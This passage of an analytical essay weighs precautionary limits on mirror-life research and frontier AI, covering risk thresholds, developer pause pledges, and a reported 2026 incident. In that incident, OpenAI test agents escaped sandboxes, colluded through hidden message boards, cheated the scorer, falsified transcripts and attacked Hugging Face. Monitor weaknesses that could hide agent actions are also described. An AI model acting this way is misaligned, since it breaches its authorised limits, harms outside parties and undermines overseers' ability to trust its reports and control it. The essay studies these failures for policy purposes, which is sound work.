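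In the same year Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with extreme risks, began funding an inquiry into the dangers. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in its biosecurity group had suggested the subject. The foundation funded Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had helped invent a way to spread an altered gene through a whole wild population and had then argued for restraint in using it. Esvelt read about microbial growth, predators and immunity, and grew more worried as he learned more. In February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, over dinner near Washington. He hoped Relman would tell him what he had missed, but Relman was troubled too.

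More scientists joined them and spent several years looking for a mistake. Relman later told a Stanford audience that they had hoped for a fatal flaw in their logic and "could not find one", as Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* reports. Adamala says she changed her mind very gradually. She decided to stop in 2023, according to the Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*, but Zadeh suggests that her team saw the danger only in about 2024.

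For most of this time, the scientists talked in small private meetings. A few weeks before publication, John Glass, who leads synthetic biology at the J. Craig Venter Institute, briefed a committee of specialists on condition that they keep the briefing confidential. Meeting privately gave the group time to look for errors before alarming anyone, but it also prevented other scientists from testing the argument until it was finished.

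The article appeared in *Science* on 12 December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates. They wrote that most of them had started out sceptical. Several had wanted to create mirror life themselves and were now arguing against it. At Asilomar, by contrast, many of the scientists who wrote the rules hoped to continue the experiments.

However, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, exists partly to reduce extreme risks, which gives it some reason to favour people who find them. Since changing its name, it has also put money into the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the organisation behind the investigation and the public warning. The best remedy for this possible bias is for other scientists to look for errors in the work, as the authors have asked them to do. Oehm, who is one of the authors, says that nobody has so far found an error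 that would make the risk less worrying.

### Molecules and cells

Adamala and colleagues want a ban on research that aims to create a mirror bacterium, and they want funders to announce that they won't support it. They would also ban some of the last steps toward creating one, such as making a complete mirror genome. They propose no new limits on studying mirror molecules or on most work with ordinary synthetic cells.

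Mirror molecules are useful in drugs because the body's enzymes can hardly break them down, so the drugs last longer. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a dialysis drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. A mirror molecule might still be poisonous, but it can't reproduce, so the amount spilled in a laboratory accident can't grow.

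Biologists in the 1970s dealt with a similar fear by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues reject this solution for mirror bacteria because the bacteria might evolve to overcome their weakness, someone might make a mistake, or other people could remove the safeguards once a weakened strain existed. Mirror bacteria might also escape the natural controls that would limit the few survivors of an ordinary weakened strain, so a single survivor able to grow might be enough to start a spreading population.

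A response plan would also offer limited protection. Doctors could give patients mirror antibiotics and farmers could plant resistant crops, but nobody could treat the soil and the oceans. Adamala and colleagues still recommend research on detection and on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, since neither requires a living mirror cell.

It is less certain how much the world would lose by never making mirror bacteria. Their main use would be to make mirror drugs. Adamala and colleagues think that chemists can make them in other ways. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's note of a roundtable of British experts, expresses less confidence, because chemists can't yet produce some of the most promising molecules in large amounts. As with the ferret experiments, the benefit is only what the bacteria would add to other methods. If that were 10,000 lives saved, and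 the disaster could kill all 8 billion people, the acceptable-risk limit would be 1 in 800,000. Nobody can show that the risk is that low, so the case for stopping holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

The *Science* paper estimated that mirror life was "likely at least a decade away". Two of its authors gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The British experts reported some agreement that it was at least decades away, but did not rule out a breakthrough. These estimates are not independent, because two of the *Science* authors, Greg Winter and Patrick Cai, also attended the British roundtable. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. It was neither a mirror cell nor truly alive, but the *Straits Times* writers take it as one sign that there may be less time than the *Science* authors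 first thought.

### Would it survive, and could it infect?

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks a mirror bacterium would do badly in the wild. He compares its situation to ours if we moved to a world where every molecule was reversed. We could not use most of the food, and the native organisms would compete fiercely for the rest. He told Zadeh that those who want a moratorium have not taken this problem seriously enough.

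Oehm's point about slow growth is only a partial answer to the objection. A mirror bacterium could spread without being a strong competitor, provided that it divides faster than it dies. Adamala and colleagues also note that many ordinary bacteria grow well in the laboratory on food without handedness. But a flask has no competitors, so we can't infer from this that natural microbes in a river or a field would leave enough of that food for a mirror bacterium. Ellington's argument is weaker inside an animal, where there might be much less competition.

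The British experts also said that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system may keep it from doing harm. Some bacteria cause disease by entering the host's cells, which a mirror bacterium might be unable to do. They concluded that nobody knows which effect would be stronger. The biologist Joshua Lederberg had been unable to settle the same question about microbes from Mars.

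The authors reply that a mirror bacterium would not need to enter cells or produce a poison to cause harm. It could grow in the blood and tissues until it obstructed their normal function. Glass compares this to cystic fibrosis, in which thick mucus keeps oxygen from getting through the lungs. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary microbiologist and co-author, adds that every species would be about equally foreign to the bacterium, so it would have no reason to specialise in one host. The reply answers the point about entering cells well, and the British experts themselves accept that even a little growth might be harmful. Whether the bacteria would find enough food in the body to reach deadly numbers is still unknown.

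The British experts also thought that some existing antibiotics would work against an infection. The World Health Organization expects only a few to work (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). Either way, the drugs might save individual patients without removing the bacteria from the places where people caught them.

Better evidence is unusually hard to get. NASA could test lunar soil on mice, and biologists could try gene splicing behind barriers and relax the rules when nothing went wrong. For mirror bacteria, the decisive experiment would be to make one, which the authors want to prevent. IFLScience reports that Michael Kay, another author, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

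Some critics object to the attention the subject gets. Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, calls mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that distracts from measurable biological threats, and Ellington asks why the money should not go to pandemics. Zadeh suggests the dispute may be partly philosophical. He links the warning to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter greatly, and describes the danger as incredibly slim.

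Adamala and colleagues' article gives no probability, so "incredibly slim" is Zadeh's own description. The argument holds even if we count only people now alive. If an escaped mirror bacterium had a 1 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, each escape would mean 8 million expected deaths. Declining to fund this work takes very little away from pandemic preparations, though monitoring and diplomacy would cost more.

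### One rule and a great deal of advice

The 2025 summit at Asilomar was one of the first meetings to discuss the warning. By April, Zadeh reports, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an "entreaty", apparently the summit's call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. More than a hundred scientists met in June at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Slides published by the National Academies listed another meeting for that autumn at the University of Manchester.

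In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute that had consulted scientists and industry, recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises not to create mirror bacteria. It hoped these would prepare the way for stronger government action.

Experts who had not worked on the warning were less sure. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports a workshop poll in which 27 per cent of participants supported a ban on research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed it and 42 per cent were undecided. Yet 80 per cent wanted governments to start considering rules, and nobody thought making a mirror organism would be risk-free.

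International bodies took up the matter in 2026. The World Health Organization published answers in February that mostly follow the *Science* article. On 9 March the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, issued a brief titled *Mirror Life*. It judged the risks of mirror molecules to be low and those of self-replicating mirror life to be "extraordinarily high", and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary global moratorium, according to *The Straits Times*. These bodies give the warning more authority, but they have added little new evidence, and none of them can compel a laboratory to do anything.

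The American funding ban is binding, but it applies to research that would create a mirror organism and seems not to cover work on separate mirror parts. It also exempts purely computational studies, unless they involve countries or institutions the government considers a concern. A company or a foreign government could still fund the creation of a mirror organism, since no treaty forbids it.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) consider how to close that gap. They want the United States to work with China first, through open research and shared risk assessments. They also want it to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A mirror bacterium would be a poor weapon because it would also threaten the survival of the government that used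 it. The greater danger is that a government might wrongly believe it could control one, and secret programmes would encourage that belief. Kalra and colleagues also reject secrecy as unworkable, because the materials and skills are available around the world.

The hardest question is how early to stop the research. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent ten years working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could help chemists discover new drugs, but the World Health Organization notes that some scientists consider building one a red line. In 2025 Zhu wrote that his laboratory was still years from success and warned against hasty bans.

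Suppose that a ban on this work delayed drugs that would save 1,000 lives a year by 20 years, at a cost of 20,000 lives. If the feared disaster would kill 800 million people, the ban would be justified only if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than

20,000 / 800,000,000 = 1 in 40,000.

That is a small reduction, and the ban might not achieve it. Other researchers might continue in secret or create a mirror cell another way. But if chemists found another way to make the drugs, the ban would do much less harm.

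Scientists who met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 still did not agree on where the red line should be, hosts of the conference reported in *The Straits Times*. The hosts suggested closer scrutiny as research approaches a self-replicating organism. Kalra and colleagues doubt that such adaptive rules would offer much protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and the first success may be impossible to undo. Gradual scrutiny could still work if scientists agreed in advance which results would trigger a halt. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva science foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines of this kind at a 2026 panel discussion.

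Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, thinks funders and journals are best placed to enforce such lines, because scientific careers depend on both. She admits this would stop only "legitimate progress".

### Why people hesitate to warn

Scientists who warn of an unlikely disaster risk their reputations. Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that they may face disapproval both as doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested this reputational risk in *Crying wolf*, which covers ten studies with 5,342 participants.

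In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Half learned that their names would be public and half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90, respectively.

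The next study tested whether the problem is worse for unlikely dangers. One group of Americans imagined a storm with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and another group imagined one with a 99 per cent chance of killing 1 million. The expected deaths are nearly the same, at 1 million and 990,000. Participants rated how willing they were to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn people anonymously, and how much they feared blame. In a later study, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences compared an unlikely but severe danger from AI with a likely but milder one.

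| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, milder danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 Americans | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The storm study gave a stronger result in China. The 381 participants there were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined. Caviola and colleagues also asked 498 elected local officials in the United States about a threat to their town's revenue. They preferred anonymity more strongly when the loss was large but unlikely, though the two groups differed by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

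These effects are consistent but modest. Even in public, the average participant in the first study was slightly more willing than unwilling to give the warning. All the participants were also reacting to imagined cases, and a scientist who might really lose a grant or a friend could behave differently.

Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more willing to speak up when someone else already has, and a simulation suggested that one early warning can set off many others. The 38 authors gave their warning together, so none of them had to go first. Objective evidence also made people more willing to warn, but there can't be much of it for an organism that doesn't exist.

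The fear of blame is partly justified. In another of the studies, judges and lawyers considered a warning less justifiable when the danger did not occur, even though the person giving it could not have known that it wouldn't. Warnings about mirror life are especially exposed to this bias because, if every country refrains from making a mirror bacterium, there will never be a disaster, and critics can say that there was never any danger.

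As a remedy, Caviola and colleagues propose systems that would let experts warn anonymously while making their field and evidence public. This might have helped Esvelt in 2019, when he had a suspicion and few allies. It would have been less useful in 2024, because the article was persuasive partly because readers could see who had signed it. The studies also suggest that people blame a mistaken warner less if the warning included an estimate of how likely the danger was, which Adamala and colleagues did not give.

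## Artificial intelligence and developers who warn about their own work

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, considered what would follow if people could build intelligent machines. He said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in AI Impacts' review). The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to interrupt a fast machine once it was running, so they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and so would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

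In January 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975, and drew up a list of principles. One is that people should plan for catastrophic risks from AI, and reduce them, in proportion to their expected impact. In May 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The AI developers have continued their work, unlike the biologists who gave up trying to make mirror life after they came to fear it.

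### Estimates without a calculation

AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk. AI Impacts points out that the theory of intelligence is much weaker than nuclear physics, and that nobody has dealt with a system more capable than all humans. Estimates therefore rest on expert opinion, which varies widely. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful AI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everybody. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, while two researchers who call themselves AI optimists put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 per cent.

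In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median probability given for outcomes as bad as extinction was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. A larger survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 had medians in the same range. Both surveys are old for a fast-moving field, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone means 400 million expected deaths. That probability is about 17,000 times the limit attributed to Compton for the atomic bomb, and it exceeds Kent's limits for colliders by a far larger factor. The optimists' 1 per cent is more than 3,000 times Compton's figure. Few people have proposed a limit for AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent if the reward were the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which would mean 160 million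 expected deaths. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound, which would mean 800 expected deaths if applied to everyone alive.

Price also answers the complaint that these probabilities are not objective, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. Engineers had no large trials to draw on when they estimated its risk. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman expected about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' rough judgement was a much better guide than the managers' target. But those engineers understood the shuttle better than anyone understands the inside of a large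 AI model, and the surveys concern AI systems that do not yet exist.

AI may also save a great many lives. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of all deaths. Delaying it by a year would then be worthwhile only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than

6,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00075,

or 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent needs the year's safety work to remove only about one part in 67 of it. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 should reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough.

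### Thresholds in place of probabilities

Since developers cannot calculate the chance of disaster, they measure what their models can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The developer tests each new model against the threshold and, if the model reaches it, adds safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares three companies' policies of this kind. ("Frontier" means the most capable models.) All three companies set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards are too weak. They also try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, since a careless test could miss a dangerous ability.

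OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework defines two main levels of hacking ability. A model reaches "High" if it can break into well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

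OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, would reach the Critical level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had placed a model at this level. Astra had a perfect score on one hacking test, but its training data might have contained some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported.

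OpenAI then had to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model taking harmful actions on its own. In tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the refusals:

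1 − 0.915<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.51.

This differs from the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI also monitors use and at first limited the most advanced functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged that these safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and went ahead with the release.

Like the one-in-a-million rule for Mars, a capability threshold covers something engineers can measure but does not settle how likely a disaster is. The value judgement lies in the word "sufficiently". The announcement gives no probability, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted a one-in-1,000 or a one-in-a-billion chance of severe harm.

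### Promises to stop

Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

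OpenAI's promise is firmer on paper. OpenAI says it will slow or stop developing or releasing systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. The promise has no exception for competitors, but OpenAI decides what is unacceptable and can rewrite the framework. In August, it announced that it would rewrite it.

Anthropic could fairly argue that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one it would break under pressure, but the condition removes the pledge when it would be most useful. When two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would let both continue with poor safeguards.

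### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the models escaped their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers they were working in, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company had no plans to release.

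The test consisted of 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck on these tasks seldom gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. They also began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

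Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at its height joined in quickly, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

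The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already found the right answer by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

### What OpenAI had foreseen

OpenAI had anticipated much of this. Late in 2025 it was already planning as though each new model might reach the High level for hacking. Researchers had known for a decade that models sometimes cheat to earn a higher reward in training, a behavior called reward hacking. OpenAI also had software that monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but did not run it on the July tests. It had also switched off many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could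 do without them, so safety depended heavily on the sandbox.

People at OpenAI noticed the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Testing continued after another alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, and by 8 July the agents had set up another one. The attack began three days later. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

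A better sandbox would have helped, but the organisational failure was more serious. Someone had seen the warning signs, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses that the company failed to act on several signs. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm and who can halt a run.

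The July incident also exposed a gap in the rules, because the model that did the damage was an unreleased prototype. Companies and governments have worried most about models that the public can use. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers OpenAI's released models, but internal ones only in some cases.

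### Would the new safeguards have worked?

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools and learn by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing needed at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

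OpenAI replayed the July records through its new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert went to the security team about half an hour after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors.

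A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet again, through a different weakness. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had clearly improved since May, when agents could use the internet for weeks, but containment had failed again after two months of work to strengthen it.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour by putting tempting targets around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The strength of this result depends on the number of tests, since by the 3/*n* rule even 100 tests without a failure would allow a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. In July, one of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched started the message board that the others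 joined. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one agent in 20,000 would misbehave, OpenAI would need 60,000 tests without a failure.

### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026. Before the Hugging Face incident, it suspended staff access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The pauses after the incident went further and mostly affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for doing them well.

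| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or resumed |
|---|---|
| After 20 July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them case by case |
| Following weeks | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned run, on hold until then |
| Late September | Paused training and testing of its most capable models |
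| 23 October | Announced that frontier training was resuming |
| 18 November | Listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives the October date. The model held back succeeds the one that OpenAI had called its most aligned, meaning the most likely to act as intended. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

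These pauses show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons while its competitors carry on. But they were short, and OpenAI chose when to start them, what they covered and what would end them. It restarted the large run two days after publishing its account of the July incident, based on its own judgment that new requirements were in place. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 was also voluntary, but it led to a public meeting where outsiders could at least watch the scientists decide how to resume.

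### Safety cases

After the September incident, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write down why a training run is safe before continuing it, ideally as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where accidents can kill many people.

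OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the full standard "an aspirational north star". The company admits that an AI safety case cannot yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, because each new level of capability brings complications that nobody has studied before. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. They ask developers to:

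- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to hack the test environment;
- have strong models attack the sandbox repeatedly to find weaknesses;
- store records of the agents' actions where the agents cannot alter them;
- check whether a model recognises that it is in a test, since it might then behave better than usual.

The records matter because, in July, agents had looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

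Several senior people, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, which is better than hoping that a busy person will stop the work. The vetoes are less reassuring, since everyone who holds one works for a company that wants the run to succeed.

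The formula for argument failure applies to these documents as well. Suppose that a safety case puts the chance of a serious escape at one in 10,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that its reasoning contains a serious hole, and an escape would then have a one-in-100 chance, the total is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. More than 90 per cent of that comes from the possible hole. One in ten does not seem too pessimistic, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July. Reducing the figure would take people who are free to look for holes and have no reason to overlook them.

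### Outside evaluators

The July investigation was a start. OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood for it and shared over a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but the three investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They had only six days, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

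METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The two researchers found problems in three weeks that OpenAI's own staff had missed, which is a strong argument for giving more outside evaluators access.

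On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to control the pace of their work, and his company promised to let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise. An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, then addressed the pace of development. Later that month six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord calls for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary.

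On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI presented the scheme as support for its commitments under the accord.

The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, that evaluators may ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Restricting whom evaluators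 can speak freely with is a particular weakness after July, when the most useful evidence was what one team knew and another did not.

Apollo secured some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each removal affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreement does not meet Altman's pledge, and both judgements seem right.

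METR wants broader access for investigations after an accident. According to The Decoder, its conditions include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. A developer can refuse any of these as long as access is voluntary. Audit laws, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, can in principle remove that choice, but the access they guarantee limits what an audit can find. A law that requires an annual report and lets the company choose what the auditor sees would add little to the November agreements.

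### Present harms

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It suggested that such talk helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

Price and his colleague Matthew Connolly replied in a letter to *Nature*, and Price expanded on the reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He argues that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, and that choices made now may limit what people can do later. Following Douglas on the costs of error, he adds that anyone who wants to set an extinction risk aside has to be extremely confident. In his view, *Nature* had no body of expertise to support such confidence because leading researchers disagreed.

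The reply refutes the claim that nobody should discuss the larger danger, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a programme that removes one-thousandth of that risk saves 80,000 expected lives. Few programmes against present harms could match that. But nobody can measure such a reduction, while people can check whether a rule against unfair hiring software has worked. A sensible budget would therefore fund work on both extinction risk and present harms.

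The two aims now overlap in some areas. The break-in at Hugging Face was a present harm, and the monitoring that might have prevented it is the kind of safeguard that people worried about extinction have asked for. The suspicion about motives also seems less justified than it did in 2023, because OpenAI has delayed its own products, though a company's warnings can still serve its interests.

### Rivals who will not stop

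A company that stops developing AI may let a less careful one take the lead. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests. The article called this irresponsible and said it strengthened the argument for American companies to race and cut corners.

Some invented figures show when that argument works. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful system matters, and that a careful company's system would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's 3 per cent. The risk is 3 per cent if the careful company stops, but averages 2 per cent if it continues and has an even chance of being first, so it should continue. But if the race makes both companies skip tests, doubling both risks, the average is 4 per cent and stopping would have been safer.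 The argument from rivals therefore assumes that its supporters' own presence in the race doesn't make everyone else hurry, an assumption they rarely defend.

The obvious solution is for everyone to slow down together. OpenAI has asked the United States to lead international standards for testing AI and reporting incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that these standards would not automatically require a licence or an official review before release. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December, the company now wants agreed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which is based on how well a model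 predicts text.

The proposal takes into account that a company acting alone is at a disadvantage to its rivals. It does not specify the limits or how a developer would pass the check, and whether it restrained anyone would depend on those details. No single funder has as much influence over AI companies as NIH had over recombinant DNA research.

### How speculative is the danger?

The July incident is the first known case in which AI agents escaped from a test, organised themselves and attacked an outside company without a human telling them to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). California's attorney general,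 who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the July incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

The incident fell far short of extinction, which would require agents to act against their instructions, escape containment, avoid detection, and then do damage that people could not stop or repair. In July the agents acted against their instructions, escaped containment, and went undetected for days, but they did not come close to doing damage of that kind. They were trying to pass a test, they got in one another's way, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Each of these limits might disappear in a more capable system, but we cannot tell from the records how likely that is.

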